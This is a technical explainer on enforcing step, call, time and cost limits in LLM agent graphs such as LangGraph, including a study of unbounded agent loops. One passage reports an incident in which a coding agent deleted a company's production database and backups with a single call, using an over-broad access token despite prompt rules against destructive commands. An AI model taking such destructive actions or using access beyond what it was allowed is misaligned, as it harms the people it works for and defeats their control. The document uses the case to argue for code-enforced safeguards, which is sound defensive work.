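# Runtime guards for agent graphs: limits on steps and actions enforced outside the model

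## What an agent graph is and why it needs limits outside the model

An agent graph is a program in which a large language model, a set of tools and ordinary code pass control to one another, often in loops. The model reads a task and writes a request to use a tool, such as a database lookup or a payment. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request or a final answer. Developers build customer-service and coding assistants this way. A runtime guard is code around such a program that can end it or refuse an action, whatever the model has written. Guards are useful because the program's running time and actions depend on text the model generates during the run, so even extensive testing can't reliably show what the program will do with a new input.

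LangGraph, a software library from the company LangChain, is a convenient example because its users define the graph explicitly. Other frameworks contain much the same loop but hide it.

### State, nodes, edges and the scheduler

According to LangChain's *Graph API*, a graph consists of state, nodes and edges. State is the data that all parts of the graph share, stored in named slots. A node is a function that reads the state, does some work and returns an update. Some nodes call a language model, while others are a few lines of plain Python. An edge determines which node runs next. A fixed edge always leads to the same node. A conditional edge calls a routing function, which receives the current state and returns the name of the next node, several names at once, or END, which marks where a path stops. START marks where the user's input enters the graph.

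By default, a node's update overwrites the old value in a slot. But new messages are usually added to the end of the message list, so the model's input gets longer on every pass through a loop.

A scheduler runs the nodes in supersteps, and all active nodes in a superstep run in parallel. LangChain divides each superstep into three phases. In the planning phase, the scheduler selects the nodes whose input changed in the previous superstep. In the execution phase, those nodes run until all of them complete, one fails or time runs out, and no node can read what the others are writing. In the update phase, the scheduler writes the results into the state. It repeats these phases until it finds no node to run or reaches a maximum number of steps. END stops only its own path, so the run continues as long as any other node is active. For example, if a routing function sends one branch to END and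 another to a payment tool, the payment still goes out.

A run is one invocation of the graph, from input to end or error. A thread is a saved conversation or job that can span several runs. For example, a customer who asks about an order in the morning and comes back in the afternoon starts a new run on the same thread. To support this, the developer attaches a checkpointer, a component that saves a copy of the graph's state, called a checkpoint, after each superstep. In an example from LangChain's *Checkpointers*, the graph START → A → B → END produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the input, one after A and one after B.

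Execution can resume only from a checkpoint. If B pauses halfway, it later starts again from its first line, and LangChain warns that whatever it did before the pause happens again. This hardly matters for a calculation, but a payment or an email is an external effect, meaning a change outside the graph. Ending the run or going back to an old checkpoint doesn't undo it.

### The line that decides whether the loop continues

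LangChain's *Quickstart* builds about the smallest useful agent graph, a calculator with tools to add, multiply and divide. It has two nodes. The node `llm_call` sends the conversation so far to the model and appends the reply. The node `tool_node` goes through the tool calls in that reply, runs each one and appends the results. A tool call is just a structured part of the model's reply, with the name of a tool and its arguments; the model itself runs nothing. A fixed edge leads from `tool_node` back to `llm_call`. From `llm_call` a conditional edge leads either to the tools or out of the graph, and the core of its routing function is this:

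```python
if last_message.tool_calls:
    return "tool_node"
return END
```

When asked to add 3 and 4, the model calls `add`, the tool node returns 7, and the model then replies in plain text. This takes three supersteps and two model calls. The first line of the snippet produced that count. If the second reply had contained another tool call, the graph would have run another round, and it would have continued for as long as each new reply contained a tool call, even through hundreds of replies.

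The quickstart's state also has a slot named `llm_calls`, which goes up by one with every model call. The program never checks the total against a limit. That is fine in a tutorial about adding 3 and 4, but a product that reuses the code will also count model calls without using the count to limit them.

Other agent loops follow the same rule. The ready-made agent in LangChain's *create_agent* repeats its loop until a reply contains no tool calls. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* documentation describes a framework in which each model call returns a stop reason. The framework exits the loop on "end turn", and runs the tools and continues on "tool use".

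### How a run ends

A run can end because the model finishes, which in practice means it replies without a tool call. It can also end because the edges lead to END whatever any model writes, as in START → A → B → END, which always takes two supersteps. Finally, a guard can stop the run. LangGraph includes one such guard, the recursion limit, which raises an error when a single run exceeds a set number of supersteps (10,007 by default). According to LangChain's *Agents*, an agent stops when the model produces a final output or the run reaches an iteration limit.

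In the calculator, the model's last reply and the arrival at END happen together, but in other graphs they may not. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, a help page for the error just mentioned, gives an example with two nodes, `a` and `b`, and a fixed edge from each to the other. No edge leads to END, so even without a language model, the graph runs until it reaches the limit or something crashes. A graph can also keep running after the model has finished, as in the following example.

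### The refund assistant

Suppose a web shop runs an assistant that handles complaints. It has the tools `lookup_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`, and a graph of three nodes:

```
START   ->  model
model   ->  tools    if the reply contains a tool call
model   ->  review   if it does not
tools   ->  model    always
review  ->  END      if the answer passes
review  ->  model    if it does not
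```

The `model` node calls the language model. The `tools` node runs any tool calls in the reply. The `review` node makes a second model call to check the draft answer for the customer, and either approves it or sends it back with objections.

In an ordinary case, a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model looks up the order, refunds 40 euros, emails a confirmation and drafts a closing answer, which passes review. This takes eight supersteps: four visits to `model`, three to `tools` and one to `review`. The graph contains two loops, one through the tools and one through the review, and model output determines whether each repeats. When the model drafts its answer, it has finished in the sense of the calculator example, but the run continues until the draft passes review. The review starts only after the refund and the email have been sent.

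The shop has two business rules:

- at most 3 refunds per run
- at most 200 euros per customer per day

The two rules look alike but cover different stretches of time. The first resets with every run, while the second spans runs and threads. If a customer gets three refunds of 60 euros in a morning run and three more in an afternoon run, the total is 360 euros, but neither run has broken the first rule. The state of the afternoon run may contain no record of the morning's refunds. Neither rule limits how long a run lasts, so an assistant that looks up the same order ten thousand times complies with both.

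### A request and a limit

The easiest way to impose a rule is to write it into the prompt, such as "stop after five attempts" or "never refund more than 200 euros". For example, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) contains prompts for agents on AppWorld, a test suite in which agents operate apps through their programming interfaces. One prompt gives the model a budget of calls and tells it to stay "strictly within" that budget. It also states that looking something up in the documentation uses up a call, and that the model will receive an update on the remaining budget after every step.

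That is good guidance. As a mechanism, though, "strictly" does nothing. The prompt is input to the model, and what comes out may or may not comply. If the sixth reply contains a tool call, the calculator's routing function sends the run back to the tools, because that function looks at the reply and never at the prompt. The instruction is a request. A limit is a number that code enforces, and here it takes two more lines at the top of the routing function:

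```python
if state["llm_calls"] >= 5:
    return END
```

The function returns END after the fifth model call whatever the reply contains, even if the model misread the instruction, miscounted, or followed a contrary instruction from a customer's email.

These two lines can enforce the wrong limit because the counter is stored in the graph's state, and with a checkpointer attached, the state carries over to the next run on the same thread. If a customer's morning run uses four of its five model calls, the afternoon run on that thread has only one left. Unless something resets the counter, the developer's intended limit of five calls per run becomes five per thread. Any node can also write to any slot of the state, which is a good reason for a serious guard to keep its numbers somewhere else.

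Instructions are still useful, because a limit caps the number of calls but doesn't improve their quality. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared when seven models chose to use a tool with when the tool would have helped. On 500 questions about people and things from real chat logs, the smallest model, Llama3.2-3B, called web search every time, although in hindsight the best policy would have searched on 57% of them. Mistral3.1-24B never searched, although its best policy would have searched on 51%. To simulate a budget of K calls, Wu and colleagues took the first K questions on which a model had called the tool, which are the calls a plain counter would allow, and compared them with the K questions where the tool helped most. The models were poor at putting the valuable calls first. So it makes sense to tell a model its budget and also enforce it. The results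 also give little reason to rely on a model's own choices instead of a limit.

### Ending runs and limiting actions

A guard ends runs and limits what they may do while they last. To limit what a run may do, the guard needs an action gate, a check that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed tool call before the call takes effect. Even strict limits of one kind do not replace the other.

A limit on the length of a run does not prevent harm that happens quickly. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, this took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the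 agent hit a credentials problem while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It then used an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data.

The agent had been given rules against destructive commands that nobody had requested. In HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, founder Jer Crane says these rules were in Cursor's system prompt and his company's own project rules, and that "both safeguards failed simultaneously". Both were text for the model to read, so neither could block a command. The story rests largely on Crane's account, and the "confession" in the headlines is more model output, which is weak evidence of why the agent made the call. For guards, the important fact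 is that it was a single call, because any step limit that lets an agent work at all allows one call.

The refund assistant can do the same on a smaller scale. A model's reply may contain several tool calls, and according to LangChain, LangGraph's ready-made tool node executes them in parallel. If one reply contains five refunds of 80 euros to the same customer, the run has broken both business rules by the end of its second superstep, after one model call. It would not have reached any sensible limit on steps or model calls.

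The opposite failure is a run that never ends, even though each action is harmless. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in the open-source project bisheng, and they confirmed 68 failures of this kind in 47 projects. The bisheng code calls a model and, as long as the model requests a web search, appends the exchange to the message history and calls the model again. The loop has no cap on calls and no timeout. It exits when the model stops requesting searches, but Hou and colleagues point out that an exit controlled by model output is not a deterministic bound. An action gate would not help, because this agent is allowed to search the web.

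Such a loop does no harm to the outside world, but each pass sends the whole history again, so the cost grows faster than the number of calls. If the first call sends *p* tokens (the word fragments providers use to meter text) and each pass adds *d*, then *n* calls send *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With 1,000 tokens in the first call and 500 more per pass, ten calls send 32,500 tokens and a hundred calls send about 2.6 million.

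The action gate can stop the lookups by refusing the twenty-first `lookup_order`, but that does not by itself end the run. The refusal goes back to the model as the result of its tool call, and the model writes another reply. If that reply contains a tool call, the loop repeats, spending money on model calls that achieve nothing. The gate cannot stop the refund assistant's other loop, in which the reviewer keeps rejecting a draft and the model keeps rewriting it, because that loop contains no tool calls for the gate to check.

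## Finding every loop and checking that a limit covers it

A developer can only limit the loops they know about, so building a guard starts with listing every loop in the program. For each one, the developer records what makes it repeat, what resources each pass uses, and which limit would end it. The developer does not have to determine whether the loop would end by itself, which no method can do for every program.

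### Listing the loops

Loops are easy to trace by eye in a graph of three nodes, but in a larger graph a standard algorithm can locate them by computing the strongly connected components. A strongly connected component is a group of nodes, as large as possible, in which every node has a path to every other. Every loop lies inside one such group. Any group of two or more nodes contains at least one loop, and so does a single node with an edge back to itself.

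In the refund assistant, the algorithm groups `model`, `tools` and `review` into one component. START and END lie outside it because no path leads back to START or out of END. The component contains two loops, and the developer has to list both, since a limit on one may leave the other running.

The search also needs to include every edge the program can follow. In LangGraph, a node can choose the next node by returning a `Command` object, even if the graph's definition has no edge between them. LangChain advises developers to annotate such a node with its possible destinations so that LangGraph can draw those edges. Without the annotation, the program can still make the jump, but the drawing lacks the edge. Tools can also return a `Command`, so even a lookup tool can send control back to an earlier node.

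Other loops never appear in the drawing because they don't consist of edges at all. Suppose the refund assistant's developers have added some ordinary error handling:

- `issue_refund` repeats its request whenever the payment provider returns an error or takes too long.
- The `model` node calls the language model again whenever a reply comes back empty.
- A script outside the graph starts a new run whenever a run ends in an error.

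Each of these is reasonable to write, and each is a loop. Another loop may pass through the customer's mailbox. If every incoming email starts a run and the customer has turned on automatic replies, each `send_email` triggers a reply that starts the next run.

### When a limit covers a loop

An effective bound is a limit that constrains the whole repeated path and does not depend on model output. Its count must rise on every pass, nothing in the loop may reset it, and the loop must stop once the count reaches the limit.

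All the loops above have an exit, but an exit doesn't limit how many times a loop can run. If a customer demands something that the shop's policy forbids, the reviewer may keep rejecting drafts indefinitely, one for refusing the customer and the next for breaking the policy. The model can leave the loop at any time, but nothing forces it to. The same problem arises when the exit depends on a tool result, an exception or a remote system. If the payment provider is down for an hour, the retry loop in `issue_refund` can run for an hour.

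Customers can also keep a loop going on purpose. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot change the code and can only send ordinary inputs, such as messages, documents and links. These inputs can influence what the model writes and which errors occur. For example, a customer could ask the assistant to keep checking the order until its status changes to "delivered".

A real limit can also fail if it sits inside the loop it should end. Suppose the developer allows ten model calls per draft and resets the count each time the review sends a draft back. Each draft can then use at most ten calls, but the number of drafts is still unlimited. Hou and colleagues make the same point about a turn limit on an agent that runs inside a larger evaluation loop. The inner limit covers the outer loop only if every repeat of the outer loop counts toward the same total. In the refund assistant, keeping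 the count from resetting during a run is enough.

You can check on paper whether a limit covers every loop made of edges by deleting the node where the count goes up and seeing whether any loop is left. A limit on reviews covers only the review loop, because deleting `review` leaves the loop between `model` and `tools`. Deleting `model` leaves no loops, so a limit on visits to `model` covers both.

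The script that restarts failed runs can undo a limit that works. When LangGraph's recursion limit ends a run with an error, that error triggers the script to start another run with the step count back at zero. If each new run gets stuck in the same way, the assistant goes on forever.

Limits at several levels also multiply. Say `issue_refund` sends each payment request up to three times, the guard allows three refunds per run, and the script starts a run up to five times. One complaint can then produce 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 payment requests. If the provider made a payment but its confirmation got lost, a repeated request may pay the customer twice.

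With only LangGraph's default limit in place, the refund assistant's inventory looks like this:

| Loop | What makes it repeat | What a pass spends | Limit that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model` and `tools` | the reply contains a tool call | a model call, plus any lookups, refunds and emails | recursion limit, within one run |
| `model` and `review` | the reviewing model rejects the draft | two model calls | recursion limit, within one run |
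| retry inside `issue_refund` | the payment provider returns an error or is slow | a payment request | none |
| repeated call inside `model` | the reply is empty | a model call | none |
| script that restarts runs | the run ended in an error | a whole run | none |
| automatic email replies | the customer's mailbox answers every email | a whole run and an email | none |

Four of the six loops have no limit. The recursion limit covers the other two, but its default allows about 5,000 rounds through the tools.

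### Why a step limit misses a loop inside a node

The repeated call inside `model` may look contrived, but Hou and colleagues found one in `ai-virtual-assistant`, a code template from NVIDIA. NVIDIA offers it to companies that want to build virtual assistants for customer service. The relevant function has the form of a graph node: it receives the state and returns new messages. In simplified form, it does this:

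```python
while True:
    reply = llm.invoke(state)
    if reply.tool_calls or reply.content:
        return {"messages": reply}
    state = add_message(state, "Respond with a real output.")
```

If the model returns neither a tool call nor usable text, the code adds a message asking for a real answer and tries again. This is a sensible way to handle an occasional empty reply, but the node will keep calling the model for as long as the replies are empty. The code sets no timeout and no limit on attempts or on the size of the history, which grows by one message with each retry.

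LangGraph's recursion limit would not end this loop, because it counts supersteps, and the superstep doesn't end while the node is still in its `while` loop. The count stays the same however many times the node calls the model. A limit in the routing function, like the two lines added to the calculator earlier, would also fail, because the routing function runs only after the node returns.

The difference between steps and calls confuses users even when nothing goes wrong. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a thread on LangChain's forum, nirgi asked about an agent that had produced 77 messages under a limit of 50. A reply based on the source code explains that one round of tool execution counts as one superstep, even if it runs many tools in parallel. According to LangChain's reference page *GraphRecursionError*, the error "prevents infinite loops", which is true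 of loops made of edges.

The developer can cover the loop in the NVIDIA code by counting inside it, for example by replacing `while True` with a fixed number of attempts and raising an error after the last one. A counter in the function that sends requests to the model would also work, since it would count every call from every loop.

LiteRAG, another project in the study, contains a similar loop with more ways to get stuck. Its planner requests a plan from a language model and repeats the request until it can parse the answer. The code catches and discards parsing errors, so a malformed plan leads straight to another model call, and a guard that relies on exceptions would not detect these failures. If the plan parses but a later check rejects it, the code resets its success flag and requests another plan.

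### Searching for unbounded loops automatically

Hou and colleagues wrote IAL-SCAN, a program that makes this inventory from source code without running the agent. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop", their name for a loop that repeatedly triggers model calls, tools or other agents with no effective bound.

A search for the words `while` and `for` would miss most of the relevant loops. In LangGraph, two calls to `add_edge` can create a loop. In AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, the loop is built into the group chat. IAL-SCAN therefore first translates each project into a common representation, which the paper calls Agent IR. Agent IR records functions, the conditions that control repetition, model and tool calls, state changes, and any limits and exits. The translation has rules for eight frameworks, so that a conditional edge in LangGraph and a delegation in CrewAI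 both become transfers of control.

IAL-SCAN builds a dependence graph from these records. Its nodes are controlling conditions, costly calls, state that grows, and the functions or workflows that contain them. Its edges show how execution can get from one node to another, including through retries and agents that call other agents. For bisheng, the project whose web-search loop appeared earlier, the graph links the loop to a model call and to an update that lengthens the message history.

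The program then looks for strongly connected components. It ignores exits in this search because they show how repetition might stop, and this stage only checks whether repetition is possible. It keeps components that the agent can reach from an entry point and that contain agent actions, costly calls or growing state. It drops familiar harmless loops, such as code that reads a long list page by page.

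For each remaining component, IAL-SCAN identifies what controls the repetition (fixed code, the model, a tool, an exception, an outside system, or a mixture) and checks whether a limit covers the path. It doesn't count the model-controlled exit in bisheng as a limit. A limit also fails the check if it is disabled, if the loop can bypass it, or if it applies to the wrong part of the program. Framework defaults count as limits, so IAL-SCAN would accept the first two rows of the refund assistant's table despite their 5,000 rounds.

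Finally, a language model, GPT-5.5 by default, examines a short extract of the code around each ambiguous loop. The model can only discard a loop, for example because the code belongs to a test, and IAL-SCAN accepts the model's reason only if the extract supports it.

### What the search found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-SCAN on 6,549 GitHub repositories of Python applications with at least one star, excluding frameworks and tutorials. Code analysis found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74. Two authors independently inspected all 74 and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms were loops with limits that were hard to trace, such as a counter outside the loop body. The 68 confirmed loops could run without limit, but the study did not measure how often they do.

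The confirmed failures fall into these patterns:

| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through runners, delegation or evaluators | 5 | 4 |

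Retries rank highest, so it makes sense to look for them first. Developers write them to make a program more reliable and may not think of them as loops.

The paper also assigns root causes, and a failure can have several. All 68 confirmed failures lack a strong bound because that was a condition for confirming them. A tool controlled the retries in 28 cases, the model controlled termination in 26, and 23 loops had no exit. In 19 cases the state also grew with each pass. The most common consequence the authors expected was wasted spending on model calls, in 65 of the 68.

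LangGraph projects account for 23 of the failures, more than those of any other framework, even though LangGraph has a default recursion limit and IAL-SCAN accepts framework defaults. Loops inside a node would explain some of the 23. But the published categories don't separate these from loops made of edges, so it is unclear how many of the 23 the default limit would eventually have stopped.

### How reliable the search is

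To see which parts of IAL-SCAN matter, Hou and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran the rest on the 264 projects that had produced candidates. They also ran the complete program three times. The table puts the two experiments together:

| Version | Candidates | Alerts | Confirmed failures found (of 68) | Other alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, run 1 | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| Complete, run 2 | 340 | 73 | 64 | 9 |
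| Complete, run 3 | 340 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Without the check of bound coverage | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Without rules for frameworks | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| Without the restriction to agent loops | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| Without the filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
| Without the language model | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

The rules for frameworks are clearly useful, since removing them raises the number of other alerts from 6 to 215. The language model also removes many alerts. The evidence for the check of bound coverage, the paper's central idea, is much weaker. Without this check, IAL-SCAN found 60 of the confirmed failures and raised 10 other alerts, the same as the complete program in its third run. The difference between these results and the complete program's first run could therefore be chance variation in the language model's answers. The model may also do part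 of the check's job, because it is allowed to discard a loop that has a strong finite limit.

The choice of language model also makes a large difference. Given the same 340 candidates, GPT-5.4-mini kept 136, which included only 41 of the 68 confirmed failures. The 272 false alarms in the last row include 266 candidates that GPT-5.5 had discarded. The paper describes a manual review of the 74 that GPT-5.5 kept, so the discarded candidates may include real failures.

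Hou and colleagues also gave the same 264 projects to Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, with three minutes for each. Codex found 50 of the 68 failures and raised 140 alerts, and it hit the time or error limit in 75 projects. Sending files to GPT-5.5 one at a time found only 23 of the failures, but this method covered at most 80 files per project and 3,000 characters per file. The comparison favors IAL-SCAN because the 68 failures are the ones it had found, so it could only score 68 out of 68.

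The other two methods flagged 239 places in the code that IAL-SCAN had not reported, and manual review confirmed 7 of them as failures. But this search covered only projects in which IAL-SCAN had already found a candidate, and nobody checked the other 6,285 repositories by another method. IAL-SCAN's recall, the share of all unbounded loops that it finds, is therefore unknown, and the 47 affected projects (0.7% of the total) are a minimum. The tool also handles only Python and works poorly with custom schedulers and with stopping rules that depend on outside systems. An alert from IAL-SCAN is a good lead, but a developer with one graph to protect still needs the inventory even if the tool reports nothing.

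### Loops that make no progress

A loop with an effective limit can still repeat useless work until it reaches that limit. An assistant limited to thirty tool calls can look up the same order thirty times and learn nothing after the first. Hou and colleagues exclude such cases when the lack of progress shows only in the meaning of the messages, because a program that reads source code can't detect it.

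MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems (Cemri et al., 2025), has 14 categories, two of which suggest how agents get stuck in loops. In step repetition, an agent needlessly repeats steps it has already completed. In unawareness of termination conditions, it fails to recognise when it should stop. These make up 15.7% and 12.4% of the failures, respectively, in the October 2025 version of the paper, which covers 1,642 recorded runs. If a loop ends only when the model decides to stop, an agent that doesn't recognise that it has finished will keep requesting tools.

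The percentages are shares of all failures found, so they don't mean that 15.7% of runs repeated steps. A language model labelled most of the runs, and the agents used models that are now old. Neither percentage appears in the first version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (17 March 2025), which gives a different set of shares.

Repetition by itself is also a poor sign of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini-3-Flash, step repetition occurred in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones. The paper suggests that some repetition may be natural when exploring a problem step by step. A guard that ended every run at the first repeated step would stop many runs that would otherwise have reached a correct answer.

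## Choosing what to count and setting the numbers

Every loop needs a limit, defined by a unit and a number. If the limit counts the wrong unit, a run can continue for hours or spend hundreds of euros without reaching it. A limit set too low ends runs that were about to succeed.

### A count that must run out

A run must end, whatever the model writes, if some non-negative integer decreases on every pass through every loop and nothing increases it during the run. The integer can decrease only a finite number of times before it reaches zero, and the guard ends the run at zero.

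In the refund assistant, the integer can be the number of remaining visits to `model`, starting at 12. Both loops made of edges pass through `model`, so every round lowers this count. Between two visits, the run passes through one other node, either `tools` or `review`. The run therefore lasts at most 24 supersteps before the guard blocks a thirteenth visit.

A budget in euros gives the same guarantee only if every pass through the loop costs at least some fixed minimum, such as a cent. If the shop runs a model on its own computers and enters the price as zero, the budget never falls, so it can't stop the loop.

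Even 24 supersteps can run forever if one never finishes. The visit count doesn't include retries inside `model` and `issue_refund`, so every node also needs a time limit.

LangGraph can set a timeout for each node. In an example from LangChain, a node that calls a model has a run timeout of 30 seconds, an idle timeout of 5 seconds and up to four attempts. The run timeout limits the length of each attempt, and the idle timeout ends an attempt that stops making progress. The node can therefore take up to 120 seconds, plus the waits between attempts.

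LangChain's *TimeoutPolicy* describes two further limitations. Under the `auto` setting, activity inside the node restarts the timer. The loop in NVIDIA's template would produce activity with every model call, so an idle timeout alone might never end it. LangGraph also relies on Python's asyncio to cancel a node, and asyncio can interrupt code only when that code hands back control. A synchronous sleep or a long calculation must therefore finish before the timeout can take effect. `issue_refund` is safer if the network request to the payment provider has its own timeout as well.

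### What each unit misses

| Unit | What a limit on it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supersteps | loops made of edges | loops inside a node, parallel tool calls, the size of each model call |
| Model calls | every loop that calls a model | several tool calls in one reply, retries inside a tool, long inputs and answers |
| Tool calls | the number of lookups, refunds and emails | the review loop, the amount of each refund |
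| Tokens | the amount of text that models read and write | price differences between models, fees for tools, slow tools |
| Money | the bill for models and paid tools | loops that cost nothing, long waits |
| Seconds | how long the customer waits | harm that happens quickly, parallel spending |

The refund assistant needs limits from more than one row of the table. A limit on tool calls would catch the first section's example of five refunds in one reply, but not the review loop.

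Steps and calls are also poor measures of cost, because two runs with the same number of model calls can cost very different amounts. Microsoft cites research in which reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, used about 20 times as many tokens as a plain model on a trivial question, with no gain in accuracy.

The guard's location also affects which model calls it counts. The refund assistant's ordinary run visits `model` four times but makes five model calls, because `review` makes one too. LangChain's add-ons for summarising old messages or selecting tools can also make model calls. A counter in the `model` node would miss all these extra calls, but one in the function that sends requests to the provider would include them. If the retry code wraps that function, the counter would also include repeated attempts.

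### LangGraph's default has changed

The Python version of LangGraph has defaulted to a limit of 10,007 supersteps since version 1.1.4, according to LangChain. Versions 1.0.6 to 1.1.3 defaulted to 10,000. The ready-made agent, `create_agent`, sets its own limit of 9,999. For agents in production, LangChain recommends a lower recursion limit or a cap on model calls.

Many older explanations give the default as 25. A reply in the LangChain forum thread *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)* quotes an older line of source code with that number, and LangChain's reference page *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* still gives 25 as LangGraph's default. According to LangChain's *Graph API overview*, 25 is still correct for the JavaScript version. A model that keeps requesting tools would therefore get about 12 rounds in JavaScript and about 5,000 in Python.

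Step limits in the thousands are common in software for long workflows. Cloudflare, for example, raised the default for its Workflows service from 1,024 steps to 10,000, as it announced in *Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance*. Such a default leaves room for very long jobs, but it is little help in deciding how many steps a refund should take.

The limit set in the code may also differ from the one enforced at runtime. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, the forum user rkauf reports setting a limit of 100, which worked on a local machine. On LangChain's hosting service, the same program still stopped at 25, and setting the environment variable for the default didn't help. A developer should therefore check the limit in the environment where the agent will run.

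### Converting model calls into supersteps

The run that puzzled nirgi made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a recursion limit of 50. The model often requested several tools at once, so the 60 tool calls took about 16 rounds, one after every model call except the last. Each model call and each round of tool calls is one superstep, so the run used 17 + 16 = 33 supersteps. If the model had requested the tools one at a time, the same work would have taken 61 model calls and 60 rounds, or 121 supersteps.

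Many agents need more than this because of middleware, LangChain's term for add-on code that runs at fixed points in the agent loop, called hooks, such as before each model call. According to the reply to nirgi, code that runs before or after the model becomes its own node and uses a superstep each time, while code that wraps around a call runs inside the existing node and uses no extra supersteps.

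The reply gives a formula for the total:

```
S = 1 + Ba + N(Bm + 1 + Am) + (N - 1) + Aa
  = Ba + Aa + N(Bm + Am + 2)
```

The symbols have these meanings:

- S is the recursion limit that the run needs in order to finish.
- N is the number of model calls.
- Ba and Aa are the numbers of hooks that run once, before and after the whole agent run.
- Bm and Am are the numbers of hooks that run before and after every model call.

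Each model call uses one superstep for the model and one for each of its hooks. Every call except the last leads to a round of tools, so N calls add N − 1 supersteps for tools. The hooks around the whole run add Ba and Aa supersteps, and the total includes one more.

The reply cites the source code of LangChain's JavaScript agent for this count. Two LangChain examples support the extra 1. In *How to control graph recursion limit*, an older LangChain guide, a graph with three supersteps fails with a limit of 3 and finishes with a limit of 4. In the other example, a loop of two nodes with a limit of 4 runs four supersteps before the error. These examples suggest that the extra 1 is a final check in which the scheduler finds no work left, rather than the move from START to the first node, as the reply says. Neither example contains hooks, so they don't test the rest of the formula.

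The reply's figures are also inconsistent in two places. The last row of its table describes an agent with one hook of each kind and a limit of 50. The formula allows that agent 48 / 4 = 12 model calls, but the table lists 9 because the calculation uses two before-model hooks. The reply also assumes that nirgi's agent has one before-agent hook and one before-model hook. For 17 model calls, the formula then gives 1 + 17 × 3 = 52 steps, yet the run finished under a limit of 50. Either that run lacked the hooks or the formula counts too many steps.

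The formula is good enough for an estimate. A developer who needs the exact number can replace the language model with a script that requests a tool a fixed number of times and then find the lowest recursion limit that lets the run finish.

Suppose a guard allows 12 model calls and checks the count in a before-model hook. A run that finishes on its twelfth call needs a recursion limit of 3 × 12 = 36. If the twelfth reply includes a tool call, the tools run once more and the hook then blocks the thirteenth model call. These two extra supersteps raise the minimum recursion limit to 38. With a limit of 36, LangGraph would raise its own error before the hook could end the run as the developer intended.

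Adding a hook later, even one that only writes a log, also reduces the number of model calls a recursion limit allows. By the formula, a limit of 50 permits 25 model calls with no hooks, 16 with one before-model hook, and 12 with an after-model hook as well. Hooks don't affect a cap on model calls, so the reply recommends capping model and tool calls directly and setting the recursion limit five to ten times higher than the expected worst case.

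### A deadline needs its own clock

Of the 38 supersteps in the last example, 37 run a node and one is probably the final check. If each node can take 60 seconds, the run can last 37 minutes. Allowing three attempts per node would raise that limit to 111 minutes, plus the waits between attempts.

To guarantee an answer within ten minutes through step limits alone, the developer would have to limit each node to about 16 seconds, which is too short for some model calls. LangChain's *step_timeout* describes a setting that limits how long LangGraph waits for a step, but that limit also applies to one step at a time. A ten-minute deadline needs a timer that starts with the run and continues through every node, retry and wait.

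The reply to nirgi includes a simple time limit. It saves a start time and compares it with the current time before each model call. That works between steps, but it can't interrupt a payment request that hangs for an hour. The start time is also stored in the graph's state, so a later run on the same thread may reuse it and stop immediately.

### Small limits can allow a large total

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent can call, much like a tool. Suppose the shop's refund assistant has sub-agents that search old complaints and product manuals. The assistant may make 12 model calls and start 4 sub-agents after each call. Each sub-agent has its own limit of 12 model calls.

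The sub-agents can then make 12 × 4 × 12 = 576 calls, and the main agent's 12 bring the total to 588. LangChain's retry middleware makes up to three attempts by default when a model call fails, which raises the maximum to 1,764 requests, even though no number in the configuration is larger than 12.

Retries in several layers multiply in the same way. Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, prevents one case of this. Its *LangGraph integration* raises an error if a node has a LangGraph retry policy, so that the developer sets the number of attempts only in Temporal.

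Cost grows even faster than the number of calls. By the formula from the first section, a first call of 2,000 tokens and 1,500 more per round give these totals:

| Model calls | Input tokens in the last call | Input tokens in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18,500 | 123,000 |
| 24 | 36,500 | 462,000 |
| 666 | 999,500 | about 333 million |

Doubling the calls from 12 to 24 multiplies the input by almost 3.8. The last row shows what could happen under LangGraph's Python default if the model accepts at most one million tokens per call. The 667th call would be too long, so the run would probably fail there, thousands of supersteps before the recursion limit. By then it would have cost about 667 euros, at 2 euros per million input tokens.

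Summarising old messages slows this growth. LangChain's summarisation middleware can start once the history reaches a set number of tokens. But writing a summary takes a model call, which has to count toward the limit too.

### One budget for the whole run

Limits don't multiply if the main agent, its sub-agents and all retries draw on a single budget. If the refund assistant has a shared budget of 60 model calls, it can make at most 60 in total, however many sub-agents it starts.

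The agents must also share the counter itself, which is easy to get wrong when they run in separate processes. Microsoft ran into this problem while testing TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agent runs. One agent searched the web and passed its findings to a second agent, which summarised them. The run had a budget of 2 dollars, but each process started its own counter at zero, so together the agents could spend 4 dollars. The program still passed every test. Microsoft moved the count into one shared ledger, so the second agent starts with whatever the first has left of the budget.

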